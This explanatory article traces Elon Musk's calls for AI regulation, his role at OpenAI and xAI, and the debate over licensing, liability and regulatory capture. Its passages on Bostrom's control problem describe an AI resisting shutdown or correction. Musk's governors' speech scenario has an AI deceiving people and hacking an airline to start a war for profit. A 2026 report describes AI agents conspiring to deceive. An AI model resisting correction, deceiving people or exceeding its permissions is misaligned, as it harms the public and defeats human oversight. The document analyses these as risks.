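# Elon Musk's public advocacy for AI regulation, 2014 to 2024

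## Musk's roles in AI and the kinds of regulation at issue

Elon Musk, a South African-born American businessman, runs the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Between October 2014 and August 2024 he repeatedly asked governments to oversee artificial intelligence (AI), which he called a threat to human civilization. During the same years he co-founded OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT, and then founded a rival, xAI. He addressed his requests for oversight to audiences including a sitting US president, a meeting of state governors and a closed forum of senators. His requests varied, and "regulation" can mean anything from a government committee that studies an industry to an order to stop work.

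### Musk's positions in the field

Musk was involved in the AI industry throughout the decade. Tesla develops self-driving software, and Musk had invested in two AI start-ups, DeepMind and Vicarious, before he first publicly called for regulation. His biography in Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, an amended annual report from 2026, gives dates for his posts at Tesla, SpaceX, X and xAI but omits OpenAI. OpenAI has published a timeline of its dispute with him, and AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contribution to the lab at $38 million.

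| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| May 2002 | Chief executive of SpaceX |
| October 2008 | Chief executive of Tesla (board member since April 2004) |
| 2015 | Co-founder of OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and one of its main early donors |
| February 2018 | Leaves OpenAI's board, where he was co-chair |
| October 2022 | Buys the social network Twitter, which he renames X |
| March 2023 | Founder and chief executive of xAI, maker of the Grok models |
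| March 2025 | X and xAI merge |
| February 2026 | SpaceX takes over the merged company |

Accounts of Musk's 2018 departure from OpenAI's board differ. *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* (Huddleston, 2018) quoted OpenAI's explanation that Tesla was doing more AI work and that leaving would remove a possible conflict of interest. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) cited four people familiar with the matter, who said that Musk tried in late 2017 to take control of the lab, make it commercial and tie it to Tesla, and quit when the other founders resisted. Both accounts can be true, and in either case any broad rule that Musk asked for after February 2018 would have applied to a competitor.

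Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and his motives became an issue at the trial in spring 2026. OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, implied that Musk's safety concerns grew stronger whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle the question of his motives. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once told the journalist Kara Swisher, "I think he does really care," as quoted in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023). But he was harsher on the witness stand, where AP quoted him as having felt that Musk "didn't really care about the things I thought he cared about."

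### Existential risk and digital superintelligence

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would be an example. Faulty driving software is not an existential risk, even if it kills many people, because investigators can study the crashes and engineers can fix the fault. Most safety rules came from studying accidents in this way. Nobody would be left to write rules after an extinction, so people who take existential risk seriously tend to want rules early.

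Digital superintelligence is Musk's usual term for an AI far more capable than humans at virtually every intellectual task. At the 2026 trial, he compared such a system to a "very smart child." He said that once the child grows up, "you can't control that child," though you can instil values such as honesty (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, developed the argument behind this worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, most goals have consequences that engineers did not foresee or want once they turn them into instructions a machine can carry out. Bostrom argues that a very capable system would pursue such a goal as written and would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off or correcting it, since either would leave the goal unmet. In his best-known illustration, a machine built to make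 paperclips converts everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or paperclip factories, without any malice. Bostrom calls preventing such an outcome the control problem, and he argues that people may have to solve it before the first superintelligence exists. Sceptics doubt that capable systems would pursue a fixed goal so single-mindedly, and in 2014 many AI researchers also thought the prospect too remote to legislate for.

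### Where the worry came from

Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter on August 3, 2014, calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes." *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reported that he hoped the same day that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system.) He also suggested James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a popular book on the same danger, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*. Around that time, he joined the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University.

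Musk's worry about AI seems to predate his tweets about it by about two years. He met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, at a conference in 2012 and then showed him around SpaceX. Over lunch, Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid ruined the Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. In Metz and colleagues' version, Hassabis pointed out that superintelligent machines could follow people to Mars. Isaacson writes that Musk said nothing for almost a minute and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor its work. Isaacson quotes Hassabis by name on the visit, so Musk is not the only source for the meeting, but his motive for the investment is harder to check.

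Musk's quarrel with Larry Page, Google's co-founder and once a close friend, is more famous, but its date is less certain. At a birthday party in Napa Valley, Musk argued that machines might replace humanity. Page answered that this would be the next stage of evolution, and called Musk a "speciesist," meaning someone biased in favour of his own species. Isaacson puts the party in 2013. Metz and colleagues, whose interviewees included two people who were there, put it in July 2015, at Musk's 44th birthday. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk also placed the clash in 2015 when he testified.

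The later date, the summer of 2015, has better support. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult, which fits a quarrel that summer. But he had already been warning the public about AI for almost a year, so the quarrel cannot have started his concern. Isaacson writes that the two friends had argued about AI on many other nights. The retelling may well have combined an earlier dispute with this one.

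Much of this account comes from Musk. He described the break with Page for Isaacson's biography, according to Fortune (2023), and repeated the story under oath in a lawsuit where it helped his case. The harshest line comes from that testimony. Musk said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page "said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives," according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Other evidence of Page's general outlook comes from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which describes Page arguing that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

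### What regulation can oblige a company to do

In March 2023 Musk told Tesla investors that AI needed "some kind of, like, regulatory authority" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'*). Such an authority might only collect information, or it might have the power to ban a product. The main options, roughly from weakest to strongest, are as follows.

| Form | What the company must do | What the company still decides |
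|---|---|---|
| Government study | Answer questions, if the law compels answers; otherwise nothing | Everything about its products |
| Disclosure duties | Report set facts, such as test results or accidents, to officials or the public | Whether and how to build and sell |
| Outside testing | Give independent examiners access to the system | How to respond to the findings, unless the law sets a pass mark |
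| Mandatory safety plan | Write down how it will prevent serious harm, and follow what it wrote | Much of the plan's content |
| Liability | Pay for harm for which a court holds it responsible | How much care to take, at its own financial risk |
| Licence | Get permission before building or releasing a system, and keep to the conditions | Whether to apply |
| Ban or pause | Stop the work in question, permanently or for a set time | Work outside the ban |

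These forms of regulation are ordered by how far the government can override the company's own judgment, but the details of a rule can change where it ranks. A disclosure duty with heavy fines may change behaviour more than a licence that officials grant to every applicant. The weaker forms have limited effect. Securities law requires Tesla to publish an annual report and have an outside auditor check its accounts, but neither duty affects which cars Tesla builds.

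Liability is hard to place on any such scale because it requires nothing of a company in advance, yet the prospect of a ruinous judgment can make the company more careful than an inspector would. It also works only if someone survives to sue and the company can afford to pay. Those are reasonable assumptions for a fraudulent chatbot, but liability and fines both fail against an existential risk.

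### The aviation, road-safety and drug regulators

When Musk explains how he wants AI regulated, he usually points to the US agencies that oversee aircraft, cars and medicines. He knows these agencies because they regulate his companies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses SpaceX's launches, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees Tesla's cars, and Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test its devices in people.

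The FAA approves aircraft before they carry passengers. A manufacturer must first get a type certificate by showing, through analysis, ground tests and test flights, that the design meets published airworthiness standards. It also needs a certificate for the factory and one for each finished aircraft. If a fault appears after approval, the FAA can issue a binding order to inspect or repair every aircraft of that type, or ground them all.

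NHTSA, by contrast, does not approve cars before sale. It writes safety standards for such things as brakes, seat belts and airbags, and manufacturers certify that their own cars comply. NHTSA then buys cars and tests them, collects complaints from drivers and investigates suspected defects. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the agency within five working days and recall the cars, which means repairing them free of charge. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order the recall, and it can fine companies that report late or hide a defect.

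The FDA is the strictest of these regulators before a product can be sold. A company needs clearance before it tests a new drug on people. It then normally runs trials in three phases, starting with a small group to check safety and dosage and ending with hundreds or thousands of patients to establish whether the drug works. FDA reviewers examine the data and approve the drug only if its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended use. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. After approval, the company must keep reporting side effects, and the FDA can change the warnings or withdraw the drug.

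An "FAA for AI" and a "NHTSA for AI" are different proposals, even though Musk tends to mention the agencies together. Under the FAA or FDA approach, a developer could not release a new model until officials had agreed that it was safe. Under the NHTSA approach, the developer would vouch for the model, release it and repair it if problems arose. Repair is realistic for a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers, but not for a model whose files anyone can download, because the company cannot take the copies back. All of these agencies also rely on measurements that engineers or doctors broadly accept, such as the load a wing can bear. AI has no equally settled test of safety, so a licensing body would have to develop one while already deciding cases.

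### Competitive races and regulatory capture

Nearly every argument over Musk's proposals involves the economic idea of a competitive race, in which each company fears losing to rivals if it alone slows down for safety. All of them might prefer a slower pace, and a rule that binds everyone would let them slow down together. This is the best reason a company could have for asking the government to restrain it, but a national rule would not bind foreign rivals.

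The release of ChatGPT in 2022 shows how such a race speeds up. OpenAI rushed the product out because of a false rumour that its competitor Anthropic was about to launch a similar one, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind. "This is wartime," Hassabis told Mallaby five months later. The review also partly blames Musk, because he helped found OpenAI, which ended Hassabis's hope of gathering the best researchers into a single careful team.

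Regulatory capture is regulation shaped to serve the regulated companies, for example by burdening their rivals. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in 1971, when he argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit. Rules can favour large companies by being expensive to follow. If a licence takes $10 million of legal and testing work, a large company can afford it, but a start-up of ten people closes. Capture can also happen when an agency lacks expertise and relies on the industry for it. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX airliner. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

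A request for regulation is weak evidence of motive, since a company worried about AI and one seeking an advantage over competitors could make the same request. Whether the rule would burden the person requesting it is better evidence. Until March 2023, Musk had no company that competed directly with OpenAI's chatbots, so strict rules for such systems would have burdened other companies almost exclusively. After that, they would have burdened xAI too.

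## The MIT warning of 2014 and the private approaches of 2015

Musk first publicly called for AI regulation on October 24, 2014, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Jaime Peraire, head of the university's aeronautics and astronautics department, interviewed him on stage during the department's centennial celebration. According to *Elon Musk Interviewed at MIT Centennial Celebration, October 2014*, the conversation covered rockets, Mars, Tesla's cars and hyperloops. AI came up more than an hour into the recording, when an audience member asked about it.

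### The exchange at MIT

The questioner asked whether Musk planned to enter the field of AI, what he thought of it in general, and whether it was anywhere near "ready for primetime." The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* includes a transcript of his reply. Musk said that people should be "very careful" about AI and that, if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was "probably that." He said he was "increasingly inclined" to favour "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level," so that people would not do "something very foolish."

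Directly after this, Musk made his famous remark that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He reminded the audience of stories about a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon, and said that it "doesn't work out."

The questioner took this to mean that no HAL 9000, the ship's computer that murders astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be going to Mars. Musk answered that the AI he had in mind would be far more complex, and that HAL was "like a puppy dog" by comparison. He was so absorbed in the subject that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat herself, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014).

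Musk did not answer the question about his own plans. He had already invested in the field, and in June he had told CNBC that he wanted to "keep an eye on" it, according to Live Science. Fourteen months after the MIT event, he announced an AI laboratory.

Musk's request for oversight was tentative. He named no agency or rule, and he did not say what a developer would have to do for officials to step in. "Some regulatory oversight" could mean a government study or a licence. In 2024 he wrote that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, but "increasingly inclined" suggests that he was still making up his mind in 2014. He also hedged his claim about the threat with "guess" and "probably," but he did not hedge his comparison of AI to summoning a demon.

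### What the demon image argues

The man with the pentagram in the summoner story believes he is safe, but so does every other summoner in such tales, including the ones who die. His confidence is no evidence that the pentagram works. A developer's assurance that a system is under control is likewise poor evidence, because a mistaken developer would give the same assurance. The summoner also cannot test his holy water until the demon has arrived. Bostrom's control problem is similar, because a method that restrains a weak system may fail on a much stronger one, and by then it may be too late to try another.

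Comparing AI to a summoned demon doesn't prove that people will fail to control it. Demons are hostile by definition and arrive fully formed, whereas engineers build AI systems in stages and can study each version before making the next. Writers make the stories end badly because few people would read about a summoner whose precautions worked. The comparison also doesn't show how likely a disaster is or when it might come. At most, it supports having someone other than the developer check the precautions.

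The demon image also fits Musk's remedy badly. If nobody can control the demon, a government inspector cannot either, and the obvious rule would be a ban on summoning it. Musk asked for much less. His answer makes more sense as a warning about careless developers, whom an inspector might restrain, but in that case the image overstates the danger.

### How the press and AI researchers responded

The demon and the threat made the headlines. Live Science quoted Musk's sentence about oversight with its hedges intact. But TIME's Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had given his warning "in no uncertain terms" and had "called for an international regulatory framework." Musk had said "maybe" and had mentioned national oversight first. The Daily Dot treated the warning as a Halloween joke and advised readers to get their cursed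 amulets and hooded robes ready.

Several AI researchers thought the danger was too distant to worry about. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, argued in an essay that November that people were mistaking progress on narrow tasks for progress towards machines with intentions of their own. He saw no reason to worry about malevolent AI for centuries. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

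Ng's comparison implies that the problem could become real one day, so the disagreement is about how early to start working on it. In his book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, later compared the field to a project to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His comparison is fairer because nobody was trying to overcrowd Mars, while AI companies were trying to build general intelligence on purpose.

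Other prominent people agreed with Musk about the danger of AI, but that did not commit them to supporting regulation. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a research organization in the Boston area, released an open letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial. Russell and Hassabis were among the first to sign it. Musk also signed, and he gave the institute $10 million that year (The New York Times, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, 2018). In April the institute's co-founder, Tegmark (2015), reported in *Gates & Musk discuss AI* that Bill Gates shared Musk's safety concerns and had asked how others could "not see what a huge challenge this is."

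In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its mock "Luddite Award" to the "alarmists" who had warned of an AI apocalypse. Its president, Robert Atkinson, singled out Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. He argued that the country needed faster progress in AI for the sake of jobs and wages, and that talk of doom hindered this.

The label "Luddite" suits Musk poorly. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines, while Tesla had begun selling a driver-assistance system and Musk had helped launch an AI laboratory the month before. Russell responded to the award by saying that nobody calls a nuclear engineer a Luddite for wanting to control a chain reaction. Atkinson's worry about policy was more reasonable than the joke, because fear can produce rules that hold back useful work and prevent no harm. Musk's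 proposal was too vague to tell whether it would lead to such rules.

Some people within the AI field also fear superintelligence. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition* reported that multiple AI "godfathers," as their colleagues call the pioneers of the field's current methods, backed a later FLI statement demanding a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely, which goes much further than anything Musk asked for at MIT.

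### The meeting with President Obama

Musk also approached the government privately in 2015. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from his lawsuit against OpenAI, which ended in a 2026 verdict for the company. His lawyers gave their version of events in the complaints, and he gave his own in testimony. The emails from 2015 are more trustworthy because they were not written for a jury.

In April 2023, as Mollman reported, Musk wrote that he had met President Barack Obama one on one only once and had used the meeting "not to promote Tesla or SpaceX, but to encourage AI regulation." In the first *Complaint* (2024), his lawyers dated the meeting to 2015 and added that Musk felt Obama had understood the dangers, "but regulation never came." In the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), they claimed only that Musk had "reached out" to Obama to discuss his concerns. On the witness stand, according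 to Axios, Musk emphasized the warning over regulation, saying, "I really just wanted to warn him about AI."

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk whether anyone else had ever claimed that his meeting with Obama was about AI safety, and whether any press report or White House statement had mentioned the subject, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Mollman noted that Obama had dinner with Musk in San Francisco in February 2015, but nothing links that dinner to the conversation Musk describes.

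Savitt's questions assumed the meeting took place and challenged only its topic. The lack of a public record is weak evidence against Musk, since presidents have many private conversations that their staff never describe. He also made the claim ten months before he sued OpenAI, so he did not invent it for the lawsuit. But he made it eight years after the event and just after founding xAI, when a long history of concern was useful to him. AI probably did come up. Musk's word is the only evidence of whether he asked for regulation or only gave a warning, and he does not describe proposing a particular law or agency in any of his accounts.

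If Musk did ask for broad regulation, he did not get it. A White House report on AI in October 2016 noted that most people who submitted comments thought broad regulation inadvisable at that stage, and it favoured adapting the existing rules for products such as cars and drones. Obama told WIRED magazine that autumn that government should regulate lightly while a technology is young. By 2018 Musk was calling his warnings futile.

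### The letter to the US government

Sam Altman was then the president of Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups and trains their founders. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that "superhuman machine intelligence," his term for what Musk calls digital superintelligence, was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he then urged the US and all other governments to regulate its development, even though he thought such intelligence was probably decades away. This was unusual for him because, as VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* pointed out, he generally thought governments regulated technology too much.

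That March, Altman asked Musk to help him write an open letter to the US government. According to the *Second Amended Complaint*, its message would be that developing AI safely required regulation. Musk agreed, and they began asking influential people in the industry to sign.

In April Hassabis, whose company DeepMind now belonged to Google, told Musk he had heard from several people about a letter to the president calling for AI regulation. Musk replied that regulation "may very well accelerate AI in the long term" if done well. Without the "public comfort" of oversight, he wrote, an AI might cause great harm, and governments might then ban the research. His lawyers quoted the reply in the *Complaint*.

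This argument differs from the one about the demon. A government can impose a ban after a disaster only if it survives the disaster, so Musk was describing a serious accident followed by a backlash, as with nuclear power after a reactor meltdown. He may simply have chosen the argument most likely to persuade a man who built AI for a living. It is a good argument to make to a company, and it partly answers Atkinson's complaint that alarm holds research back. But it supports only enough regulation to reassure the public, which could be far less than preventing extinction would require.

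Five days after contacting Musk, Hassabis announced the first meeting of an ethics board that Google had promised when it bought DeepMind. Musk joined the board and offered to host the meeting at SpaceX. Musk's lawyers wrote that he came away convinced that the board was a façade meant to slow regulation. They gave no evidence for that motive beyond his impression, and since Google had already promised the board, it could have met that spring anyway.

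The founding emails do not include a draft of the letter, and in the two complaints Musk's lawyers described only its purpose. So nobody outside the group can say whether it asked for a new agency, a licence or a set of reporting duties. Altman's blog post is the best available guide to what he might have wanted. He suggested that developers periodically show regulators what their systems could do. He thought that past a certain point, governments might require them to work on computers with no internet connection and to let outsiders review parts of the code. He also wanted public money for groups that followed the rules. These ideas are much more specific than Musk's remark at MIT, but there is no evidence that Musk endorsed them or that the letter included them.

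### Why the laboratory came first

On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not." In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI," in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, and promised that "obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation." Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation."

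The promise was easy to make because there was hardly any regulation of this kind to comply with. The letter was their one joint effort to change that, and a month later they put it off. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the exchange. On June 24 Altman sent Musk a plan for the laboratory that covered its mission, its first seven to ten staff, its governance and Musk's own part in it. In the last paragraph he wrote about "the regulation letter." He thought they should "wait for this to get going," meaning the laboratory, and then he would release the letter himself. He would present it as the result of thinking about what constraints the world needed "now that we are doing this." He expected more people to support it by then, and said he was happy to leave Musk off as a signatory.

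Musk answered that night: "Agree on all."

Those three words answered a long email, and Musk may have given its last paragraph little thought, but he did not object to it. Altman's reason for waiting seemed sensible, since a call for constraints carries more weight from people who will have to follow them. The delay also had a drawback that neither man mentioned. The laboratory would start work, hire people and compete with Google before anyone had asked the government for rules, and its founders would then have a stake in what those rules were.

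Leaving Musk off is harder to explain. Altman's wording suggests that Musk had asked to stay off the list, but Altman may equally have been offering to leave him off. Musk had no general objection to signing public appeals. On July 27, barely a month later, his name was on an FLI letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons (Huddleston, 2015, *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons*). That ban would have applied to arms makers and armies, whereas the regulation letter concerned the kind of work his new laboratory was about to do.

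Musk may have had a more innocent reason to keep his name off the letter that the laboratory's co-founder planned to publish alongside it. He seems to have wanted to keep his role in the laboratory quiet until late in the year. According to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, he told Altman in November that he would have to "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement," which would "come as a shocker to many."

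The letter probably never came out. In the *Complaint*, Musk's lawyers stated that it appeared on October 28, 2015, with more than 11,000 signatures, including those of Musk, Hawking and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. They seem to have confused it with the FLI letter of that January, which all three men signed and which asked for research. Altman planned to leave Musk off the letter and to release it only once the laboratory was under way, which it was not in October. The lawyers did not repeat the claim when they described the letter again in 2025.

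OpenAI announced its founding on December 11, 2015. Under Altman's plan, the letter was now due. But the opening paragraphs of the announcement, which he and Musk drafted that week, didn't mention regulation. They were about benefiting humanity, spreading the technology widely and being free from the need to make a profit. Musk told Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

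At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave the jury another reason for starting the laboratory. *Elon Musk Testifies That He Started OpenAI to Prevent a 'Terminator Outcome'* quoted him as saying that Musk had lobbied for regulation, including with Obama, "but the government was not stepping up." Musk may well have felt that way after talking to the president, but this does not explain the treatment of the letter, which the government had not received. In the June email, Altman also gave no sign that he had given up on officials.

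The founders did plan some controls, but they kept them in their own hands. In October 2015 Altman proposed a safety board, with himself and Musk as its first two members, to serve as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he suggested bylaws requiring the board of directors to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. This arrangement can work while the directors are careful and agree with one another, but outsiders have no way to intervene if they don't. The summoner in Musk's MIT analogy, who relies on his own pentagram to control the demon, is in much the same position. Within two years, Musk and his co-founders were fighting over control of OpenAI.

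Hassabis soon challenged the plan to spread the technology widely, warning Musk in a January 2016 email that publishing AI openly was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, partly agreed. He told Musk it would make sense to "start being less open" as the laboratory got closer to building AI, and Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI had also added a competitor to the race that worried Musk. In February he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

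That April a New York Times journalist asked for Musk's response to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had called Musk's fears "hysterical." In an answer he sent to an aide, Musk called AI a double-edged sword and said the wise course was to approach it with caution and keep its power "widely distributed," out of the control of any one company or person. He added, "That is why we created OpenAI," but did not mention regulation.

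## The 2017 speech asking US governors for proactive regulation

On July 15, 2017, Musk asked the governors of US states to regulate AI before it caused a disaster. He was the closing guest at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association (NGA) in Providence, Rhode Island. More than 30 governors attended, according to the association's *NGA 2017 Summer Meeting*. Musk answered questions, first from Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada, the association's incoming chair, and then from other governors, although people usually call the event a speech.

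As at MIT, AI was not the planned subject. The National Governors Association's *Nevada Governor Brian Sandoval Announces Elon Musk To Appear* announced a conversation about new technologies in energy and transportation. Well into the session, Sandoval passed on someone else's question about whether robots would take everybody's jobs. He was grinning as he asked it, according to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*. Musk answered seriously, and only a small part of his answer was about jobs.

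### The case for acting before a disaster

At MIT, Musk had asked for oversight without explaining why ordinary regulation would fail. In Providence he gave a full argument. The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology* has a transcript of the whole session, and the e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview* has a separate one of this answer, which differs only in small details of wording. The argument runs as follows:

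1. Governments normally regulate an industry only after bad things happen and the public protests, and setting up an agency then takes years.
2. AI is a risk to "the existence of human civilization," whereas car accidents, airplane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food harmed some people but not society as a whole.
3. Governments must therefore make rules for AI before the harm, because if they wait to react, "it's too late."
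4. Companies are in a competitive race and cannot slow down alone, because a rival that keeps going "will crush you."
5. A regulator must therefore slow all of them at once and let them continue when it is convinced that this is safe.

Musk called this being "proactive in regulation, instead of reactive." Proactive regulation means rules made before serious harm occurs.

His account of how regulation begins is roughly right for the industries he knew. Congress first required federal safety standards for cars in 1966, when about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year. It created the FAA in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed all 128 people on board. Nuclear power is an exception. In 1954 Congress required private companies to get a licence for a reactor, three years before the country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened. The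 government could act early because it had built reactors and knew more about them than any company did, an advantage it did not have with AI in 2017.

Musk's argument depends mostly on his claim about civilization, and he gave little evidence for it. He told the governors that he had seen the most advanced AI, a statement they could not check. He also mentioned robots that learned to walk within hours, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go years earlier than many people expected. These examples show that AI can progress faster than people forecast, but a program that wins at Go is far from one that could end civilization. Brooks, the roboticist who had dismissed such fears in 2014, objected to this leap in a TechCrunch interview excerpted in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017). He said people saw AlphaGo win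 and concluded that the machine "can do just about anything."

Brooks, however, was wrong to expect that AI would take centuries to become powerful. He told Axios' *Robots overhyped, overfeared* that AI was "not inherently powerful" and that this might be different "in hundreds of years." Colvin (2026) reported in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* that, nine years after the Providence meeting, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company called for more government oversight after a series of hacks in which AI agents conspired to deceive people. Hacking is a much smaller harm than extinction, but these hacks show that AI became powerful within a decade.

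Even if AI could destroy civilization, reacting would be too late only if no smaller accident came first, or if one came and left too little time. Musk half admitted that there might be warnings when he said that people would not know how to react until they saw "robots going down the street killing people." That would be terrible, but the survivors could pass laws. His case is stronger if it rests on speed, because an agency takes years to set up and AI might go from its first serious accident to an unstoppable system in less time than that. Nobody in 2017 could say how long the gap would be, and waiting is reasonable for someone who expects decades but not for someone who thinks it might be months.

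Musk's point about competition has better support. The rushed release of ChatGPT in 2022 fits it. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reports that leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, which also fits, because executives who could slow down alone without falling behind would have less need to ask in public. Still, "cannot" is too strong, since OpenAI survived after holding back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse.

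Musk blamed shareholders for the pressure to develop AI quickly, saying they would ask why a company was not moving faster. But OpenAI, which he co-chaired at the time, was a nonprofit with no shareholders, and he had still urged it to pay whatever it took to keep up with DeepMind. Evidently, a founder's fear of losing can drive a race even without pressure from investors.

The last step, a regulator for "all the teams in the game," was a strange request to make of governors. A governor can sign rules for companies that do business in one state, but DeepMind, whose program Musk cited as his example of alarming progress, was based in London. If the danger was as he described, he needed Congress and probably a treaty, which the governors could at best have pressed for.

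### Hickenlooper's question and the war scenario

John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, asked how leaders should deal with something so large. Musk said the first thing was "to try to learn as much as possible" about the issues and AI's progress. He then described "a deep intelligence in the network," the danger he considered hardest to grasp because it had no body. He said such a system might use fake news, spoofed email accounts and fake press releases to start a war.

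Musk gave the example of an AI told to maximize the value of a portfolio of shares. The AI works out that it can do this by buying shares in defence companies, betting against companies that sell consumer goods, and starting a war. It hacks into an airline's routing server, sends a passenger plane over a war zone and anonymously tips off one side that an enemy aircraft is overhead. Musk was thinking of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile had brought down over eastern Ukraine three years earlier, killing all 298 people on board. He remarked that he was "digging my grave here" and stressed that he did not think an AI had caused that crash.

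Musk's example is Bostrom's paperclip story with a more realistic goal. Yann LeCun, the head of AI at Facebook, told NPR that week that people who fear a robot takeover are projecting, because the wish to dominate others comes from testosterone and not from intelligence (*Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). Musk's example answers this objection because the AI in it has no wish to dominate and aims only to raise the price of its shares.

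The example is weaker as evidence for a threat to civilization. The plan works only if soldiers believe the tip and fire. A crooked human investor could try the same thing, and hacking an airline is already a crime. The real downing of Flight 17 worsened relations between Russia and the European Union, as Musk said, but did not start a war between them. His story would have needed a further step, perhaps an escalation to nuclear weapons, to end civilization.

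Hickenlooper was impressed. He told NPR that "you could have heard a pin drop" and that he had thought about the speech more than anything else at the meeting. He described different dangers from Musk, though, talking about weapons and about attacks that cut off a city's electricity or water, which governors already worried about as a cybersecurity problem.

### Ducey's objection and the order of steps

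Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, was less convinced. He said he had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations and was surprised that Musk wanted them "before we know exactly what we're dealing with." He said that if someone announced the invention of an explosive gas with no colour, smell or taste, people would demand a ban, and there would be no natural gas. He asked what type of regulation Musk had in mind "beyond slow down."

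The history of natural gas partly supports both Ducey and Musk. In 1937 a leak that nobody could smell blew up a school in New London, Texas, and killed about 300 people, most of them children. Texas then required gas companies to add a strong odour. The remedy was cheap and left the industry intact, so Ducey was right that a ban would have been a mistake. Regulators could choose it because they understood exactly what had gone wrong, which also supports Ducey's position. But they acted only after the deaths, which was the pattern Musk wanted to avoid.

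Musk replied that "the first order of business would be to gain insight," because the government did not have any. He wanted a standard regulatory agency that would first learn what AI companies were doing and then write rules to protect the public. His reply is the origin of the approach that can be called insight before oversight.

Musk answered Ducey well by accepting that lawmakers should not regulate what they do not understand. But his answer fits badly with what he had told Sandoval a little earlier, when he wanted regulators to tell every company to "just pause and make sure this is safe." A regulator needs something close to the power to grant or refuse a licence to do that, while an agency that is still gaining insight can only ask questions. Musk did not say whether companies would have to answer them.

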